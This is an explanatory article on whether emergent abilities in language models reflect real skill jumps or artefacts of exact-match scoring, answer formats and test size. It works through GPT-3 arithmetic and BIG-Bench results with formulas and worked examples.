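# Exact-match scoring, learned answer formats and apparent emergent abilities in language models

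## Emergent abilities, scoring rules and required answer formats

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The usual evidence is a curve of scores on the same test across a family of models of increasing size. The scores stay at zero or at the level of guessing for the smaller models, then climb steeply. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about what such a curve shows. The larger models may have gained a skill, but the curve also depends on the scoring rule and on whether the models have learned to give their answers in the format the test requires.

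### Tokens, loss and prompts

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, digits or punctuation marks. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a token in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 covers about 0.7 of a word on average. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next.

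A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text and has not been tuned to follow instructions, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Researchers get a base model to do a task by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some solved examples (Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100) followed by the new problem. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. The examples show the model both what the task is and what an answer should look like, without changing its parameters. GPT-3 did somewhat worse at arithmetic with one example or none, and Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that adapting to the task, or at least recognising it, mattered for getting the answers right.

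Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and researchers average this over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The loss falls very regularly with scale, meaning the size of the training effort in parameters, training tokens or training compute. (Compute comes in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the fall with power laws. When neither data nor compute is the bottleneck, for instance, the loss is

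L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues extended the trend in compute by another two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it.

### The curves that jump

Scores on particular tasks do not always follow the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases from earlier papers where scores rose abruptly with scale. They called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do, a definition that later work has mostly adopted. In practice, they looked for performance that was near random up to some scale, called the point of emergence, and well above random after it.

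Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of eight sizes questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 2,000 random problems for each kind of sum, and counted only exactly correct answers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report that no model under 6 billion parameters got even 1% of the three-digit sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model got 80%. Wei and colleagues put the point of emergence at 13 billion parameters, or 2.3·10²² FLOPs, where accuracy starts to rise noticeably, although most of the increase comes at larger sizes.

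The other much-cited curve comes from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so the chance level is 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports scores of 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9% for four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest. DeepMind's Gopher models showed the same shape. Every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

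Wei and colleagues' list runs to more than twenty entries. A selection:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters at emergence | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3·10²² |
| 4–5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1·10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1·10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0·10²³ |
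| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0·10²³ |
| Same word, same meaning? (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5·10²⁴ |
| Word problems with written-out reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3·10²³ |
| 8-digit addition with written-out steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9·10¹⁹ |

These figures are dated, and even in 2022 they did not hold for every model. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. In the last row, writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters, once researchers had fine-tuned models (trained them further, on the task) to do so. That is less than a four-thousandth of the size of the GPT-3 model that first managed four-digit sums from a prompt. The scale at which an ability emerges therefore depends on the combination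 of model, training and test procedure.

### One question under five scores

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains the dispute using the sum 100 + 278, which equals 378. In the hypothetical case considered here, a smaller model writes 376, a larger one writes 378, and each digit counts as one token.

Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to the target string and 0 otherwise, so the smaller model gets nothing. A partial-credit metric rises as the answer gets closer. Token edit distance, for example, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target. The answer 376 is one edit away, and −9.34, the magazine's example of a really bad answer, is five away. (The measure knows nothing about numbers: 978 is also one edit away.)

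The models can also be given four options: 278, 376, 378 and 478. Multiple-choice accuracy is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. Continuous metrics, such as the log-probability of the right option and the Brier score, use the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the squared error between the model's probabilities and the correct outcome, summed here over the options. The scores below assume that the smaller model gives the four options probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15, and the larger one gives them 0.08, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.12.

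| Score | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance (lower is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability of 378 (higher is better) | −1.05 | −0.87 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.615 | 0.502 |

The probability of the right option has changed by 0.07. Accuracy has risen from 0% to 100%, while the continuous scores have changed slightly.

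Every score also has a resolution, the smallest success rate it can detect. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will most likely score zero on a test of 2,000 sums with one attempt at each.

Besides giving no credit for near misses, exact match can reject correct answers because of their wording. If the answer key says "378", a model that writes "The sum is 378" gets 0. Test designers reduce this problem by ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles, but *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, exact match still rejects correct answers that come with extra words. Partial credit does not fix this. If each word or number counts as one token, "The sum is 378" is three edits from the target, while the wrong answer "376" is one edit away, so token edit distance ranks the wrong answer higher. The remedy is an answer extractor, a program that finds the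 final answer in the model's text and compares it with the key. Extractors have format requirements too, such as a fixed phrase or a box around the result.

### Letter format and cloze format

Multiple-choice tests impose a form too, and two are in common use.

| | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | What is 100 plus 278? A. 278 B. 376 C. 378 D. 478 Answer: | What is 100 plus 278? Answer: |
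| What the scorer compares | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token | The probabilities of "278", "376", "378" and "478", each tried as the continuation |
| Correct choice | C | 378 |

People take such exams in letter format, and Hendrycks and colleagues used it to score GPT-3 on MMLU. Other papers call this symbol-based or lettered scoring. Brown and colleagues used cloze format for most of their multiple-choice tests, which is closer to what a base model already does. In cloze format, the model never sees the options side by side, so it doesn't have to connect an answer with a label.

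In cloze format, a longer answer is less probable because it contains more tokens, and an unusual phrase is less probable than a common one whatever the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes this as confusing how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as language. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, lists the usual adjustments: divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or compare the option's probability after the question with its probability after a bare "Answer:". The last method helps when the right option, such as "Whirlpool bath", is a less common phrase than a wrong one, such as "Bathtub". No adjustment works for an option like "none of the above", because its meaning depends on the other options, which are not in the prompt.

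Neither format is a neutral window on knowledge, and researchers still use both. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares them across 22 models.

### Three explanations of a jump

Perhaps the skill itself changed abruptly. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers, and a shallower network will fail however well it does everything else. This could happen even when the loss curve is smooth. Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves, much as daily weather varies more than the seasonal average. If some skills do change abruptly, some jumps should remain under continuous scores, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*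 (2024) argues that some do.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that the metric may instead have hidden steady progress. Exact match requires every token to be right, so the score on long answers can stay near zero while the model gets better at each token. A multiple-choice question is marked wrong until the right option becomes the most probable, however much its probability has risen. With too few test questions, low accuracy can also be indistinguishable from zero. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on the correct answers improved on six tasks at scales where the ordinary scores did not, though they judged the lack of partial credit to be an incomplete explanation.

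Some of this disagreement is about words. Jason Wei has replied that the right answer is all that matters in arithmetic, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that looks sudden under one metric and gradual under another should count as emergent. A stronger objection comes from Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. The smooth improvement in per-digit accuracy is little help to someone who needs to know when a model will start getting whole sums right, unless it can be used to predict that point.

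The remaining possibility is format acquisition, in which the model learns to give answers in the form the scorer requires. A smaller model may be capable of answering correctly but lose marks because it writes a sentence where the test requires a number, or cannot match the option it has selected to the letter C. Gu and colleagues found that, early in training, one 7-billion-parameter model scored at chance on MMLU in letter format, while its cloze score was already informative. There is an earlier hint in the original MMLU paper, where UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, ahead of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result is only suggestive, because the fine-tuning could have taught the model to reason about questions as well as to answer them in the expected way. Hendrycks and colleagues also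 scored UnifiedQA by the overlap between its text and the options, so it did not have to produce a letter.

The metric explanation and the format explanation both make the jump look like an artefact of testing, but they need different experiments. To test the metric explanation, a researcher rescores the model's existing outputs under another rule. Rescoring cannot settle the format question, because a model that has not learned what the answer letters are for might put a probability of 0.25 on each of the four. Its Brier score would then be 0.75 on every question, however much it knows about the subject. To test the format explanation, the researcher needs new outputs, either by asking in a format the model can already handle or by teaching it the required format first.

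### Separating format from accuracy

A small formula shows how much the form alone can do. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.

observed score = f·a + (1 − f)·g

Here f is the share of answers in the required form, a is the accuracy of those answers, and g is the average credit for the other answers, which is 0 under exact match.

Suppose that between a smaller and a larger model, accuracy among well-formed answers (a) rises from 0.40 to 0.55, while the fraction of answers in the required form (f) rises from 0.02 to 0.95. The smaller model scores 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8%, and the larger one scores 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5225, or about 52%. On a chart, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy among well-formed answers rose by only 15 percentage points. If both models had used the required form 95% of the time, they would have scored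 38% and 52%.

A multiple-choice test behaves similarly, with a different floor. If a badly formed answer amounts to a guess among four options, g is 0.25, and the same changes in f and a raise the score from about 25% to about 54%. Here f is the share of questions on which the letter the scorer reads reflects the option the model favours. This is harder to observe, because the scorer always reads off some letter.

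The formula can mislead, especially about a, which covers only answers in the required form. For example, suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and a model's accuracy is 0.80 on the easy ones and 0.20 on the hard ones, or 0.50 overall. Early in training, it uses the required form on 18% of the easy questions and 2% of the hard ones. Then f, the share of answers in the required form, is 0.10, and a is 0.74 because nearly all the well-formed answers are to easy questions. Later, the model formats every answer correctly, and a drops to 0.50. The model's skill has not changed, but a researcher who treats a as a measure of skill would report a sharp decline.

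The two factors also multiply, so there is no unique way to divide a jump in score between them. In the first example, the score rose by about 51 points. Raising f before a attributes 37 of those points to format, while raising a first attributes all but a fraction of a point to it. The line between format and skill can also be unclear. Requiring an answer without working is formally a rule about format, but it makes a long sum harder.

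### Why forecasters care

A sudden jump in three-digit addition is harmless, but a dangerous ability could follow the same kind of curve. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that harmful abilities may appear at a larger scale even when tests on smaller models showed no sign of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, still describes sudden jumps as a planning problem and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions help with dangerous chemical synthesis among the behaviours that forecasters try to anticipate.

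Some forecasting already works on a small scale. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting point, and used an early change inside each network to predict when it would learn to continue repeated sequences. This gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities with a known internal precursor, which leaves out most of what a safety team would want to forecast.

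The three explanations have different implications for such a team. If the metric hid steady progress, a finer score on current models may help predict the abilities of later ones. If a model lacks only the answer format, a score of zero on a test of hazardous chemistry doesn't show that it is safe, because people may already be able to get the knowledge by asking in another way or fine-tuning the model a little. If the skill really does arrive abruptly, neither a finer score nor an easier format will reveal it in advance.

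## GPT-3 arithmetic: how exact match turns steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their metric explanation on GPT-3 arithmetic because it was a prominent case. They first derived a jump from a smoothly falling loss, then scored the models' answers in two ways to see whether the jump would disappear.

### From a smooth loss to a jump

Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

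loss = (c/N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token is

p = exp(−loss)

and this rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Suppose next that the answer to a sum is L tokens long. Exact match requires all L of them to be right. If each token is right with probability p, whatever happens with the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L

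Token edit distance mostly counts wrong tokens. If the outputs always have the right length, its expected value is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

(An appendix to the paper has L(1 − ε) instead, where ε is the probability of an error. That is a slip, and the formula in the main text is the right one.)

For an answer of five tokens, the two scores come out as follows.

| p, chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact match, p^5 | Expected edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
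|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77.4% | 0.25 |

Raising p by 0.1 always lowers the edit distance by half an edit. The same increase adds 0.4 percentage points to exact match when p starts at 0.25, but 33 points when it starts at 0.85. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, the early gains are too small to see, so the later ones look like a new ability.

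Longer answers also need larger models to reach the same exact-match score. Under the power law, a model must be L^(1/a) times as large to reach a given score on an L-token answer as on a one-token answer. With a = 0.5, a five-token answer needs a model 25 times as large. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states a similar result for any answer with k separate fields. This account fits GPT-3's results, where three-digit sums succeeded at a smaller scale than four- and five-digit ones.

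Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration. Their argument doesn't depend on that exact form, but it does require the loss on the answer to fall smoothly. A smooth fall in loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee this, because sums are a tiny part of that text.

Published scores allow a rough estimate of how fast the loss on the answer has to fall. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 went from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If exact match equals exp(−L·loss), where L is the number of tokens in the answer, the loss per token fell by a factor of about 11, whatever L is. For ordinary text, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted gives a fall of about 18% over the same step. For a three-token answer, the probability p of getting each token right would have risen from 0.43 to 0.93, so exact match exaggerated an improvement that was already large.

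The same scores also offer some support for the metric explanation. A power law through those two points (with a about 0.94) predicts a score of 0.5% for a 6-billion-parameter model, and no smaller GPT-3 model reached 1%. One smooth curve, much steeper than the one for ordinary text, can produce both the flat stretch and the jump.

### What a test of 100 questions can detect

In the top row of the table, where p = 0.25, the expected accuracy is about 0.1%, or one right answer in 1,024. If a researcher gives the model 100 questions, the chance of recording a score of zero is (1 − 0.001)^100, or about 0.9. Any other score will be at least 1%, which is about ten times too high.

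Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as one divided by the number of questions, so a 100-question test cannot produce a score between 0 and 1%. At p = 0.25, a researcher would need about 3,070 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer. Sampling many answers to each question also helps, as researchers have done with code generation.

Scoring each token separately avoids much of the problem. The same 100 outputs contain 500 tokens, of which about 125 should be right, give or take ten. That is enough to measure p quite well, even though 100 outputs are too few to distinguish the model's exact-match accuracy from zero.

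Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 problems for each kind of arithmetic, which gave their scores a resolution of 0.05%. At p = 0.25, a test of that size would still record no correct answers about one time in seven, but it can easily distinguish 1% accuracy from 0. Most of the flat stretch in the original GPT-3 curves must therefore come from the shape of p^L, and the size of the test adds little.

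### The GPT-3 experiment

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 family models that outsiders could query through OpenAI's interface in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. (The family includes InstructGPT, the GPT-3 models that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions.) They asked the models to multiply two 2-digit numbers and to add two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They collected answers at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

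If the metric explanation is right, scoring the same outputs with a different metric should remove the jump, and it did. Exact match showed a sharp rise on both tasks when the answer had four or five digits, but the same outputs improved smoothly from one model to the next when scored by token edit distance.

The explanation also implies that the small models' accuracy is low but not zero, so a larger test should detect it. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems and found that all four models, including the one with 350 million parameters, scored above chance on both tasks.

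The last prediction was that as answers get longer, exact match should fall geometrically, by about the same factor for each extra token, while edit distance should grow roughly in a straight line. Both patterns appeared, at least approximately. This is the weakest of the three results because longer answers tend to come from harder problems. For example, 3 × 2 has a one-digit answer, while 47 × 68 has a four-digit one.

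The finding that edit distance improves smoothly rests on four models. Most of the rise in accuracy happens between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. The four models did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit sums. A line through so few points will usually look smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves name sparse sampling of large models as one of three causes of apparent jumps, and the same sparseness makes it hard to rule out a kink in the edit-distance curve.

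The paper's conclusions became more modest between versions. The May 2023 preprint described metric choice as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year described it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and its limitations section begins by stating that the paper does not claim that language models cannot have them. The milder wording fits the later evidence better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews that evidence and also concludes that metric choice explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

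### Errors that come in patterns

The formula p^L assumes that each of the L tokens in an answer has the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is untrue, but defend it because the formula produces curves that look like the published ones.

For a single question, no such assumption is needed. The probability that a model, sampling at temperature 1, writes the whole answer is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the correct tokens before it. The trouble starts when one average p stands in for every token of every question. Take five-token answers of which 80% of the tokens are right overall:

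| How the errors fall | Exact match | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has exactly one wrong token | 0% | 1.0 |
| Errors fall independently | 33% | 1.0 |
| One answer in five is wrong throughout, the rest are perfect | 80% | 1.0 |

So the same edit distance can occur with anywhere from 0% to 80% of the sums correct. If errors cluster in a few answers, exact match no longer turns steady improvement into a jump, and a jump in exact match would also appear in edit distance.

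Real errors fall into patterns. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits and eight solved examples in each prompt. When the sum had more digits than either number, the model got 8.25% of the problems right. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. That is close to the top row of the table, where most of the answer is right and exact match is near zero.

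The cause was the model's tokenizer, which groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and the groups in the question do not line up with those in the answer. Singh and Strouse added commas to the numbers to make the groups start from the right. Accuracy on their initial set of problems rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

The derivation treats every digit as a token, but GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for only some three-digit numbers, so 710 might be one token while 711 was two. When the answer to a three-digit sum is a single token, L is 1 and exact match equals p, so the exponent can't account for a jump.

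A more recent test found roughly independent errors, though in fewer places than the formula assumes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, mostly leading ones from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits. Many of the mistakes were at "close carries", where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries a 1, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. They then took problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got through before its first such error. The counts were roughly what you would expect if a model had the same independent chance of error at every close carry, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model, fit this pattern best. Several other models were more reliable at the last close carry than this pattern predicts.

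About one column in five has a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If a model fails at 2% of close carries and makes no other mistakes, it gets 0.98^15, or 74%, of these sums right. Using the number of digits as the exponent would give 22%. The exponent should count the steps at which the model is likely to go wrong, which first have to be identified. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues more generally that errors concentrate in a small set of key tokens whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text. Addition fits the claim about concentration but not the one about growth, since the number of close carries grows in proportion to the length of the sum.

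Bie and colleagues also found that a model sometimes misaligns the two numbers, adding them as if one had shifted by a digit or more, which makes almost the entire answer wrong. For most of the models, the edit distances of wrong answers therefore form two clusters, a low one with many missed carries and a high one with many misalignments. An average edit distance that falls between the clusters isn't typical of the errors in either.

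### Where the answer format comes in

In the paper's appendix, the formula for exact match begins with two more factors: the output must contain no extra tokens, and it must lack none. Schaeffer and colleagues then drop both, explaining that they have no good model of how often a language model writes too much or too little. A model that answers "The sum is 378" has added tokens, so the dropped factors are where many format errors would have entered. With f again standing for the share of answers in the required form, and p now measured on those answers only, the formula becomes

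exact match ≈ f·p^L

Edit distance does not separate f from p, because extra words add edits too. As larger models omit the extra words more often, the average distance can fall as smoothly as it would if the models were getting better at adding. A smooth edit-distance curve is therefore good evidence that the outputs did not change suddenly, but it reveals little about which part of them was improving.

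Format also affects the token probabilities that the derivation starts from. A model that would normally begin its reply with "The" gives "3" a low probability as the first token, however well it can add. The loss on the answer therefore penalizes the model for favoring a different format as well as for any error in the sum.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't report the share of outputs that consisted of a bare number, so f is unknown for this experiment. Other results suggest that it varies considerably between models and tasks. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) mentions work in which models stopped giving numbers at all as the numbers in the problems grew. In that case f falls as L rises, and format failures could be part of the decline with length that Schaeffer and colleagues predicted and found. But when Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 eight solved examples, they counted only 0.5%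 of outputs as invalid or of the wrong length when the answer was longer than the numbers added.

GPT-3's scores also rose with the number of examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues report that the largest model got 4.0% of four-digit additions right with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. On two-digit multiplication it got 19.8%, 27.4% and 29.2%. The examples may have helped partly by showing the answer format. But both tasks call for a bare number of similar length, so if format explained all of the gains, both scores should have risen by a similar factor. The addition score rose more than sixfold and the multiplication score by about half. Either the examples helped with the arithmetic itself, or the model's difficulty with the format depended heavily on the task.

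Bie and colleagues kept most format errors from affecting the scores by using an answer extractor that deleted all commas and picked out the string of digits closest to the correct sum. If the sum was 1234, the extractor accepted "1234" and "The answer is 1234", but also "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999". Some models still wrote numbers at least 50% longer than the correct one, occasionally with thousands of digits. Answer extraction can't distinguish whether these models added incorrectly or failed to stop writing digits.

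### What a near miss is evidence of

The derivation explains how a jump can appear without a sudden change in the models, but it doesn't show that the small models could add. A low edit distance means that many of the tokens were right, and a model can get tokens right without doing the sum.

A hypothetical model multiplies pairs of two-digit numbers whose products have four digits. It gets the first digit by estimating the size of the product and the last digit from the last digits of the two factors, and it guesses the two middle digits. On average it gets 2.2 digits right, for an edit distance of 1.8, and its exact-match score is 1%, which is 100 times the rate for guessing all four digits. A large enough test would show that this model is well above chance, as the bigger test did for all four GPT-3 models, even though it guesses half of the digits.

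Models do use something like the first of those shortcuts. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested small open models, including Llama 2, on problems such as 592 × 392, which is 232,064. The models confidently and correctly predicted that the answer begins with a 2. A person would normally reach that digit at the end of a long multiplication, but according to the paper, the models probably had not carried one out.

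Wrong answers can contain information about the right one. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. So the model often got the approximate size of the product and the parity of the tens digit right, even when it got the digit itself wrong. Token edit distance gives no credit for this. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in similar-sized models from Meta and Google, so it doesn't hold for language models in general.

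*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tracks the probabilities that GPT-3 models of increasing size give to different answers to "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models favour small numbers near those in the question. Somewhat larger ones begin to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest give 24 a high probability. The models therefore improved well before 24 became the most likely answer, as the metric explanation requires. But the smallest models seem to have been repeating numbers like those in the question rather than multiplying inaccurately, and the probabilities can change smoothly even when larger models start doing something different.

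The best evidence that GPT-3 was calculating comes from its largest version. Brown and colleagues noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in working out a sum rather than remembering one. They also searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to account for its scores. The disagreement is about the smaller models, and they report no similar inspection of those models' errors.

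### Whether 37 deserves any credit

The most common objection to partial credit is that it measures the wrong thing. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei points out that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no use to that person, and Wei thinks any rule for giving it credit would be arbitrary. He also worries about incentives, because researchers work to improve whatever a benchmark rewards.

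The objection that partial-credit scores are arbitrary has some force, because two such scores can rank the same mistakes in opposite order. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) scores arithmetic by exact match, by edit similarity and by relative error, which is the size of the mistake as a fraction of the right answer. It notes that relative error favours models that get the leading digits right. If the answer is 38, then 98 is the better answer by edit similarity, since it is one edit away and 40 is two, but 40 is better by relative error, since it is off by 5% and 98 by 158%.

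Schaeffer's defence of partial credit has this problem too. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he calls exact match and similar metrics "very harsh judges". The article adds that under exact match, a sum that is off by one digit scores no better than one that is off by a billion digits. Token edit distance fixes that, but it does not rank 40 above 98, and most people would take a near miss in arithmetic to mean an answer close in value.

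Partial credit does not always produce a smooth curve either. Wei and colleagues had already shown three tasks on which the jump remained under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, standard scores for comparing a text with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in their appendix that BLEU and the version of ROUGE they examined also change steeply with the error rate. In their simulations, ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. Their argument requires a score that changes in proportion to the error rate per token, and many partial-credit scores do not.

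Wei is right about usefulness, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not need to dispute it. They write that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they recommend continuous or linear metrics for forecasting how scores will change with scale. An answer of 37 can be useless to a user and still help with that forecast. They dispute the other half of the definition of an emergent ability, that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

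Wei accepts this in principle. He writes that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact match, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The GPT-3 experiment does not supply that evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues scored all four models and compared the shapes of the curves, but they did not use the three smaller models to forecast the accuracy of the largest.

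Such a forecast would have been difficult. It requires measuring p for the small models, extrapolating it to the large one, and then converting it to accuracy on whole answers, which magnifies small errors. If the true p is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.8, the predicted accuracy on a five-token answer is 33% instead of 59%, assuming independent errors. Measuring p is easy enough in arithmetic, because anyone can compare digits. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, points out that for many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, we may not know how to split the task into simpler, predictable parts until after we have solved it.

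## BIG-Bench: whether the jumps belong to the tasks or to the metrics

The GPT-3 experiment covered two arithmetic tasks and four models. To test whether the metric explanation holds more widely, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to BIG-Bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), which is the source of more reported jumps than any other test collection. Quanta Magazine describes it as 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. The tasks range from unscrambling words to spotting sarcasm. Each task has a preferred metric, and BIG-Bench often scores the same answers with other metrics too.

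### Sixty-seven jumps in 210 tasks

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand for their 2022 paper. They did not use a numerical rule because any definition of "near-random" would involve subjective judgement. Two of them went through the tasks together and called a task emergent only if both were confident that it was.

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Near random, then well above it (emergent) | 67 |
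| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| No model better than random | 45 |
| Other, such as too noisy or unrelated to scale | 40 |

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the first model to manage each of the 67 emergent tasks. It was a GPT-3 or LaMDA model for 25 of them and one of Google's PaLM models for the other 42.

The kind of task was a weak predictor of emergence. Analogical reasoning and emotional understanding were among the categories with the highest share of emergent tasks, while arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share, which Wei and colleagues had not expected. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the metric would be a better predictor. They argued that an ability that really emerges should do so under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps created by the metric should be concentrated in the few metrics that distort steady progress.

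### A formula for suddenness

To search BIG-Bench for jumps automatically, they used a formula from the benchmark's own developers. It divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model size to the next:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The emergence score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the emergence score is 85 divided by the median step of 10, or 8.5. According to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100. The survey describes this threshold as too strict and suggests that scores from 20 to 100 might also count, but the score of 8.5 in its example is below that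 range too.

The formula is a bigger problem than the cutoff because its score depends heavily on the number of models. A straight line that rises in equal steps over 13 sizes, the number in the LaMDA family, scores 12, which is higher than the survey's example. With three sizes, the score cannot exceed 2. Results of 5%, 5% and 90% give 1.4, while a steady rise through 5%, 47.5% and 90% gives 2, so the jump scores lower than the straight line. PaLM came in three sizes, and most of the 67 emergent tasks first showed emergence with PaLM.

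The formula also favours metrics with a floor. If most of the smaller models score exactly zero, the median step is zero and the emergence score is infinite. Exact match often produces these zeros, but log-probability almost never stays exactly the same from one model to the next.

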